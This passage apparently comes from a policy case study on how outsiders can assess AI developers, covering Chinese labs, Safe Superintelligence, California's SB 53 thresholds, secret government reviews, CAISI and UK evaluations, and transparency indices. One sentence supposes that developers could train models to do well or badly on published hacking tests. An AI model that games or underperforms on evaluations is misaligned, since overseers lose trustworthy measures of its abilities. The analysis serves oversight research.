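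A week later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. Exame notes that the announcement did not identify any model versions, destination countries or individual documents. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax gave slightly more detail, saying it had registered some recent models and some it had not yet released. Officials therefore had at least basic information about models the public had not seen.

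In a case study, this is evidence that the two companies followed a procedure. It does not show that officials found the models safe, or how closely the companies work with the state. The filings may also affect what outsiders can study in future. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) warns that the proposed controls could limit foreign access to China's most advanced models.

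### Language, travel and interviews

Coverage of the registrations also shows the language problem. The Business Times' headline said the companies had won approval, while Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese headline said they had completed registration. "Approval" suggests that officials examined the models and consented, whereas "registration" may mean only that officials received a form. A quotation in The Business Times' article includes the phrase "registration process", so a careful reader could notice the difference, but someone who read only the headline would probably overstate the state's role.

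Researchers who read Chinese sources can avoid such errors and often learn things earlier. In November 2024, two months before most people in the West had heard of DeepSeek, the newsletter ChinaTalk translated an interview with the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, from the Chinese technology publication 36Kr. ChinaTalk has since drawn on 36Kr's reporting for its account of DeepSeek's flat hierarchy and preference for young researchers. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) also uses private conversations with Chinese engineers and executives to explain why so many companies followed DeepSeek in publishing weights.

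Unlike a private conversation, a translation can be checked against the original. An interview with a chief executive is also the company's account of itself, even if many English-language profiles repeat it.

Visiting in person is harder. A foreign team that wanted to question DeepSeek's researchers in Hangzhou, as METR did at OpenAI, would need visas, fluent Chinese and an invitation from the company, and employees might reasonably worry about talking to them. Meeting abroad isn't easy either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

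Concordia AI and Fangcun don't have the language problem, so their reports are especially useful, but they work under the same government as the companies they test, and a foreign reader can't easily tell whether they avoid some subjects.

### Whether open developers are easier to study

Developers that publish their models vary widely in how open they are about everything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM and AI21 Labs an average score of 81 out of 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not send the researchers a report on their practices, but neither did Anthropic, so not reporting to one survey is weak evidence about a company's general attitude. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has answered safety surveys from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies.

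In October 2026, the Beijing developer Moonshot took the unusual step of disclosing that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without this removal scored 90.5 percent. Outsiders can use the published weights to test K3.1 Pro's hacking skills themselves and retrain it to see how easily the missing skills return, but they would need the comparison version to measure what the removal achieved. Moonshot has said less about the training data it kept. Nvidia's page for the earlier Kimi K3 lists the size of the training data and the method of collecting it as undisclosed.

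A developer that publishes its models' weights can also stop doing so with its next release. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, as Bloomberg reported. Researchers can still download and examine Alibaba's earlier open models, but they have at best black-box access to the new flagship, and the company did not offer them more access to its records or staff in exchange.

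An open developer is therefore easier to study if the question is how its model behaves or what happens inside it. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, but it is easier to study than DeepSeek if the question is what managers knew, how fast research is going or how well staff monitor internal models. Scientists who need weights work on models like DeepSeek's, and their findings may not apply to closed ones. Detailed accounts of life inside a developer come almost entirely from the United States. Outsiders can rarely trace a behaviour from a decision inside a frontier developer to its effects inside the model, because they seldom have good access to both the organisation and the model.

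## Safe Superintelligence and other new developers: little or nothing to test

Unlike DeepSeek, which shows outsiders its models but little of its organisation, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows them almost nothing of either. SSI is an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion. In November 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch could still find no model, paper or product from SSI.

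This is deliberate. SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning it plans to build AI far beyond human ability without selling weaker models first.

### What outsiders know about SSI

SSI's funding is the best documented thing about it. The company announced a first round of $1 billion in September 2024 on its updates page, which had only one other entry at the end of 2025. Sutskever gave a total of $3 billion in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia invested in July 2026, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the $5 billion figure comes from Bloomberg. Adding this to Sutskever's total gives about $8 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* warns that online company profiles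 give totals from $3 billion to $14.1 billion, and that one lists a made-up $1.2 million in revenue.

An analyst can safely conclude that a small company with this much money could work for years without customers, but can conclude much less from the valuation. It rose from $5 billion to $32 billion in about seven months while SSI had no revenue, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Radical Ventures, which invests in several similar companies, writes that the appeal was SSI's people and what they were pursuing, rather than anything they had demonstrated. The $32 billion figure is also 20 months old, and nobody has published a newer one.

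Staff numbers are rougher. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* summarises a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that put the staff at about 20. Estimates in 2026 are around 50. The Journal's sources said SSI discouraged employees from naming the company on LinkedIn, and one said job candidates had to lock their phones in a signal-blocking cage before entering the office. Analysts often use LinkedIn to estimate how many people a company has hired and from where, so they will probably undercount SSI's staff. FutureSearch could verify only two people at SSI as former senior staff of the three biggest labs. Nobody outside SSI knows how many of its staff work on safety.

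Sutskever's interviews are good evidence of what he intends, or at least of what he is willing to say he intends. Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change if progress took a long time, that people benefit from seeing powerful AI in the world, and that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. But when the conversation turned to a machine learning principle that might explain how people learn so quickly, he said circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. The interview therefore can't support any claim about whether SSI's methods work.

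FutureSearch's timeline places this interview in July 2026, beside the Nvidia deal, although another of its pages correctly dates Sutskever's remarks to late 2025. Because SSI announces so little, the error could lead a reader to think that Sutskever softened his position when the new money arrived, rather than eight months earlier.

SSI's deal with Nvidia is the most informative recent event. Nvidia (2026) announced that its next-generation hardware will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, but neither company gave the starting point. Nvidia was more specific about its deal with Thinking Machines Lab, another new developer, which is to get at least one gigawatt of the same hardware. Analysts can compare that figure with other companies' data centres, but they can't make the same comparison for SSI without knowing its starting point.

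Nvidia also wrote that it had invested after getting "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". At least one outsider has therefore seen some of SSI's research and liked it enough to invest a lot of money. But Nvidia sells SSI its chips, now owns part of it, and published no findings. In its August forecast, FutureSearch treated the praise as a business partner's endorsement of a research direction rather than an independent assessment of a model, which seems right.

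### The launch that did not happen

In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI would launch its first model within days, citing Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI. The article also cited a post by an unnamed Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company. It then explained how SSI's model apparently updated its own weights while reading a document.

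No launch followed. Baker may have been misinformed, or SSI may have changed its plans, and outsiders cannot tell which. In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38 percent, and later cut it to 8 percent. A case study can cite the Globes article for what an investor was saying that month, but not for how SSI's model works, because nobody has shown that the model in question was SSI's.

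### Thinking Machines and other young labs

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company is younger than SSI but much easier to study because it has released products. It sells Tinker, a service for customising AI models, and released a model called Inkling in 2026. In November it launched a second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small.

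Thinking Machines said Inkling 2 Small writes too much, formats text badly and sometimes picks the wrong software tool when it has many to choose from, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. Customers can check these faults themselves. They can also compare the model with its rivals, but this takes some care because benchmark scales can change. Inkling first scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of benchmarks. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, but it looks worse only because Artificial Analysis had changed the scale. On the newer scale, Inkling scores about 25, and in October the top five models scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch.

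Reflection AI also gave outsiders something to test when it released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026. The model scored 30 on the same index. Ineffable Intelligence is closer to SSI, having released no model, paper or product by October. David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Google DeepMind, founded it in late 2025 and raised $1.1 billion. The British government's Sovereign AI fund is an investor, so Members of Parliament can at least ask ministers what the fund learned before investing, a route British outsiders lack with SSI.

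Published safety plans are scarce too. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2025 SSI's website had no framework, only a promise to advance as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company has published nothing on its research since. The promise includes no measure of safety or capability, so nobody could show that SSI had broken it. Thinking Machines has published a policy on releasing weights and followed it for Inkling 2 Small, keeping the weights closed until outside safety testing was complete. This is a real commitment, but narrower than a full framework, which would also cover models the company uses but never releases.

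Some older companies also still need to publish full frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026): DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral. The index credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with published frameworks.

### How new labs drop out of comparisons

None of the new labs is in that index. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies partly from the 11 April 2026 Arena leaderboard, which ranks released models. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems, and wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research "toward superintelligence-level" systems.

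That description fits SSI well, but DeepSeek was already in the index and had released earlier models. A company that has never released anything can't enter through the leaderboard and has no previous place in the index to keep. The institute has a sensible reason for this rule, since it relies mainly on public information and would have very little to give its graders. But 12 of the index's 37 indicators, those on safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, and governance, do not require a released model. The institute could send SSI the same survey it sends the others, and even a refusal would put on record that SSI had been asked.

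Tests of models leave out a lab that has no model to test. Leaderboards can also miss a lab whose models do something unusual. AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is working on models that predict how an environment will change. FutureSearch points out that a text-only leaderboard would not show the lab's progress.

Young companies are also hard to investigate through former employees, because they have so few. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a company with 3,000 employees loses 300, and a journalist needs only a few of them to talk. SSI would lose five, so it could probably guess who had spoken even if the journalist withheld the name. The best-known person to leave so far is Gross, SSI's first chief executive, who left in June 2025 and joined Meta. In a short message announcing his departure, SSI thanked him and gave no reason.

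Many companies are missing from such comparisons. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 start-ups, often called neolabs, that researchers had founded over two years with a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent, or at most ten, had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion, but it invests in the sector and may define it more broadly. On either count, a study of neolabs based on their products would cover a minority of them and would probably overstate how much most neolabs care about customers.

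### The thresholds in California's law

Disclosure laws could in principle yield information about companies that researchers can't access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have fewer duties.

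The new labs' revenue is well below the law's threshold. Their status in 2026 depends on revenue from 2025, when Thinking Machines was in its first year, Reflection had not yet released its first open-weight model and Ineffable had barely begun. SSI had nothing to sell in either year. Nvidia's revenue would count towards SSI's total only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and an ordinary minority stake would not give it control.

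By estimate, the computing power used to train Inkling 2 Small is almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The model uses 17 billion parameters for each token. If Thinking Machines trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. The company also used a large run of reinforcement learning, which counts toward the total, but that run would have needed nearly 30 times as much computing as the initial training to reach the threshold.

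Outsiders can't do this calculation for SSI today, but its new hardware should make the threshold easy to cross. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028, with 0.06 gigawatts at the low end of its range. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, and does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, even the low figure would power 30,000 chips, which would reach 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks.

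SSI would then be a frontier developer under California law, but still not a large one. It would have to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, or a report on any model until it released that model. Lawmakers had good reason to spare small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of size for a company that may have received ten times the revenue threshold from a single investor.

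### Redefining "frontier model"

Forecasters have also had to adjust their definitions. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* estimated when six new labs would first have a frontier model. Under the obvious definition, a model near the top of a public ranking, SSI would never have one, however good its technology became, because it submits nothing for ranking.

FutureSearch therefore used two definitions. If a lab releases models, one of them must reach the top five on a recognised index. If a lab doesn't release models, reporting and independent expert assessment must credibly establish that it has a model of that class. The median forecast was April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines.

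These dates refer to different events. Reflection's is the date its model does well on a test, which anyone can check the same day, while SSI's is the date outsiders become convinced it has built a frontier model. If SSI built one in January 2030 and outsiders found out in April 2031, the forecast would be exactly right as defined, but 15 months later than the date the model was built. FutureSearch acknowledges that SSI's secrecy could delay recognition for years.

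It predicts that the news will emerge through leaks and expert assessment, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. But Anthropic had a long series of public models for comparison, and it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that could describe what the model did. SSI has no such series of models and no outside organisations in that position.

The forecast for SSI is also very uncertain, ranging from November 2027 to July 2039. The median was early 2029 in August and has since become about two years later, although the only news from SSI was a launch that did not happen. FutureSearch attributes at least part of the shift to the general difficulty of catching up with larger rivals. That is a reasonable way to forecast with so little evidence, but it means the SSI date mostly reflects what FutureSearch believes about the industry.

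### Whether a lab without a product poses little risk

One could reply that none of this matters much yet, because outsiders can't get dangerous advice from a model they can't reach or use it to commit crimes. SSI has had far less computing power than the leading developers, so its models may well be weaker than publicly available ones. Sutskever also argues that staying out of the market spares the company some difficult trade-offs, and a lab with no launch date does have one less reason to cut a safety test short.

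This is a good reason to examine Anthropic and OpenAI first, but it covers only harm that comes through customers. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one that OpenAI used only internally, and thieves can steal weights from a company that has never sold anything. The reply therefore fails once a lab's internal models can do serious damage on their own or if stolen.

Outsiders would have trouble telling when SSI had reached that point. They might use its computing power as a rough guide, but Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb", according to the Journal, and a more efficient method could achieve a lot with modest computing power. A first release could also shock people, since neither evaluators nor the public would have had weaker versions to learn from. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to put more weight on releasing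 AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it hard to imagine systems they haven't seen.

SSI could let an evaluator that builds no models and owns no shares test its best internal model in confidence, and report only whether it was more dangerous than models already on sale. That would answer the most pressing question without requiring SSI to publish its research. SSI opened its research to Nvidia before accepting its investment, so it can hardly object to all outside access.

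## National programmes: reviews and projects kept from public view

A government can classify an AI project so thoroughly that outsiders don't know it exists. SSI, by comparison, hides its research but has a public name, well-known founders and investors who talk to reporters. Governments also use AI companies' models in classified work and test them before release. Reporters often conflate these activities, although evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. For example, an army may buy access to a chatbot without building a frontier model, and an agency may test a model's hacking skills without using the model for anything else.

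### What public records reveal

Published budgets mostly show projects that a government is willing to make public. The US Energy Department, for example, openly runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. American intelligence agencies publish their total annual spending with almost no breakdown, so even a very expensive secret project could go unnoticed. A missing budget line is also hard to interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the president had ordered it to form. The Treasury may have found the money elsewhere or done very little to form the clearinghouse.

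Contracts are more useful for studying how governments use company models, because they name a supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those figures were spending limits, and the agreements did not show what staff would ask the models to do. OpenAI later signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A researcher can therefore establish that classified use is official policy and name a supplier, but can't measure the use or judge how well the models performed.

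Outsiders tend to learn the terms of deals between governments and AI developers when something goes wrong. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had agreed, the public might never have heard about the request.

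Legislators can question officials, but officials may answer in private or not at all. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating wartime spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The army was building the plant to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to develop an atomic bomb.

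Official reports can show that somebody wants a state AI project without showing that one exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a US commission on relations with China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts for such work, though experts dispute how far the law reaches. A state project might then operate inside a private company, and an outsider who found the contract could easily mistake it for an ordinary purchase.

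### The framework that the White House did not publish

More public documents exist on American reviews of company models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified process for testing their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply to this access. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

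Officials had until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials briefed selected companies and told them the framework would stay private, which Semafor confirmed with people familiar with the meeting. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Three of the companies most likely to face review therefore helped to shape rules that the public could not read. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

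Most public knowledge of the review framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the White House meetings. By their account, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Several officials would take part in each review, and the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

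An analyst who read only the executive order would not know that the framework excludes open models. The preference for nearly finished models also matters because a review at that stage would miss earlier internal use. But a case study should make clear that these details come from anonymous sources who spoke to one outlet.

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tests, and criminals could learn which attacks the government thinks a model can carry out. Officials seem to have less reason to hide how long a decision takes or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a simpler test, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies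 to them. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. If they didn't, the government would learn more about companies it already knew well than about the others.

Outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a review without seeing the review. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. An analyst can therefore tell that the delay lasted about twelve days, but not what officials tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

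The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar complaint to Semafor about "de facto licensing". The sequence of events suggests that OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, but OpenAI described a request, not an order. Both episodes also happened before officials had finished the framework, so they are limited evidence of how it works now.

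### Forty evaluations, few of them public

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, also evaluates American models under voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence" after Trump told federal agencies to adopt that term in autumn 2026. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which few other outside testers get.

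The public sees a small and unusual selection of this work. The assessments on NIST's news page mostly concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, along with a few tests that CAISI ran jointly with its British counterpart. CAISI can download an open Chinese model and publish its findings freely, but it needs an American developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. As a result, CAISI's detailed public findings cover models that outsiders could have tested themselves, and outsiders learn very little about the models that only the government and the developer could test.

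CAISI's silence about an American model does not show that the model passed. CAISI may have found nothing alarming, found something and told only the developer, or never tested the model. Even a complete set of its reports would have a large gap, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre unclassified evaluations, while the NSA director uses classified ones to decide which models the framework covers.

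Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry, because CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. This position would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing an American developer. Nobody can show from the published reports that it has done so, because the reports that would settle the question are not public.

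### An accord with public terms and private results

The administration was more open about its next agreement. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, and Trump posted the text on social media. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee both (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

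In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, which does not commit them to that date. Outsiders can compare the companies' announcements with these promises, which they can't do for the August framework, but they may never learn what an auditor found.

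### Britain's more open institute

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary agreements, but publishes more of what it finds. In May 2024 it reported results for five models from major developers, including their answers to more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology and how easily users could get around their safeguards. It identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The results showed how capable the leading models were as a group, but a case study of any one developer could not use them. Later that year the British and American institutes published joint tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute has since published detailed results on the hacking abilities of other named models.

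The institute still keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, according to its published approach to evaluations. It aims to release only some results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and security-related material. Outsiders therefore can't repeat many of its tests or tell whether the published results are typical. In May 2026 Microsoft announced similar testing agreements with both institutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. If both test the same Microsoft model, outsiders will be able to compare how much each publishes about it.

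### Counting AGI projects from open sources

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first survey of active projects to build AGI, including any run by governments. Baum searched openly published information and found 45 projects, recording features such as each project's country, type of institution, stated goals, military connections and work on safety.

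The follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 projects across 37 countries, up from 45 projects in Baum's first list. Most of the increase came from better searching. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) reports that only 15 of the projects were new since 2017 and that the overall number had barely changed. If so, 57 of the 72 already existed when Baum made the first list, which must have missed at least 12 of them, or about a fifth. It missed more if some of the original 45 had closed by 2020.

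Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A search of open sources can find only projects that someone has published something about, so it misses secret ones. The count could still be too high if some of the listed organisations were doing little serious work. Both surveys also warn that projects may differ from their public descriptions. For instance, most corporate projects did not state that they sought profit, though many presumably sought it. A project with a military sponsor could similarly leave that out of its description.

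Statisticians can estimate how many items two searches both missed, but the method doesn't work for projects that governments hide. Suppose one search finds 40 projects, a second, independent search finds 60, and 30 appear in both. The second search found three-quarters of the first search's projects, so it probably found three-quarters of all projects, which makes the total about 80. The two searches together found 70, so about 10 remain. This calculation assumes that every project had a similar chance of being found. A project that a government has successfully hidden has almost no chance of appearing in either search, so the estimate leaves it out. The method also requires independent searches, and the second AGI survey was an update of the first.

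### Looking for signs of a hidden project

A large AI project needs electricity, chips and skilled people, so an analyst might try to infer its existence from these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check one another's AI work. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread one training run across many sites.

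Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, such a site would draw about 10 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, twenty of these sites could together reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 12 days. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen this, perhaps by a lot, but satellite images and electricity records would show twenty ordinary buildings instead of one enormous one. High power use at a known site wouldn't prove that a model was being trained there, since the operator may be answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency.

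Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies make them. But a government may buy them for weather forecasting or nuclear weapons simulations, and a secret project may rent computing power from a company that bought its chips openly. The tracking that Scher and Thiergart propose would need inspectors in data centres or tamper-proof devices on the chips, neither of which is available to an academic working from sales figures and customs data.

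Job advertisements are even more ambiguous. An agency hiring machine learning engineers with security clearances may be building a frontier model, but it would also need such people to test companies' models or install those models on classified networks. A secret project could avoid advertising by borrowing staff from contractors.

Researchers who suddenly stop publishing may have joined secret government work, but they may also have joined SSI or still be at Google DeepMind, waiting for permission to release a paper.

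Several of these signs together are less convincing than they look. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a hidden project, and that chip purchases surge in 80 percent of countries with such a project and 40 percent of those without. Seeing a surge raises the chance only to about 10 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 17 percent. In practice the second sign would add less, because a commercial AI boom increases chip purchases, power use and hiring all at once.

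The Allies faced a similar problem with Germany's atomic programme during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and wanted heavy water, which some reactors use, from a plant in Norway. Many Allied scientists concluded that Germany might be ahead in a race for the bomb, and this fear helped launch the Manhattan Project.

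Germany did have a uranium programme, as the signs suggested, but the mistake was about its size and progress. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and the remaining effort was a modest attempt to build a reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. American investigators became confident of this only in November 1944, when they found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. An analyst of AI could make the same mistake by detecting a government research group and then assuming that it rivals OpenAI.

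Academic records gave better clues in that war. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working in Britain, checked the lecture lists of German universities and found most physicists teaching their usual courses, which suggested that Germany had no huge bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and correctly inferred that they were working in secret. Both men were watching a small field whose researchers normally published their findings. AI has far more researchers, and many of the best already work for companies that restrict publication, so a lack of publications is now a much weaker clue to secret work.

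People with inside knowledge can often answer questions that indirect evidence leaves open, such as what a building is for when investigators have only its electricity bill. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including those about how developers build their models. But someone who reveals a classified project may go to prison, and a journalist with a single anonymous account may have no second source to check it against.

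## Rating companies from public documents: how missing information becomes a score

Surveys of AGI projects can list only the organisations that someone has written about. Where companies publish more, outside analysts can rate them by asking the same questions about each company and turning the answers into a score. This lets readers compare companies without reading thousands of pages. But no company publishes enough to answer every question, so the raters must decide how to score missing answers.

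The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, so a missing answer is itself a result. The AI Safety Index rates how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, so a missing answer leaves its raters with less evidence.

### One hundred questions about disclosure

Wan and colleagues published the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in December 2025. The index rates developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its later use. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail.

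The team asked 23 companies to report on their practices, and seven agreed. For six others that it considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team searched public documents and wrote the reports itself. It left the remaining ten unscored. One had replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. Microsoft and Nvidia also declined, so they have no score, which looks better in a ranking than a low score.

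Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, agreed in 89.4 percent of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many also exchanged emails or met with the team. The companies corrected or added to about 19 answers each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. That is almost a quarter of the final average, so a company that ignored the team's emails could score well below its rivals without being any more secretive.

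The final average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Meta 31.

All points count equally. A company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at launch, which only four did. Some comparisons hardly depend on this weighting. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, so it would rank higher under almost any weighting. Google's lead over Amazon depends much more on the weighting. Google earned ten points that Amazon missed, but Amazon earned eight that Google missed, and a reader who cared most about those eight could reasonably rank Amazon higher.

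### How much transparency fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the team, reports the latest fall but notes that the criteria had changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, says the team made several indicators harder to meet. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine were unchanged.

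The earlier 21-point rise is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the team gathered all the information from public sources, but in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and each released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise.

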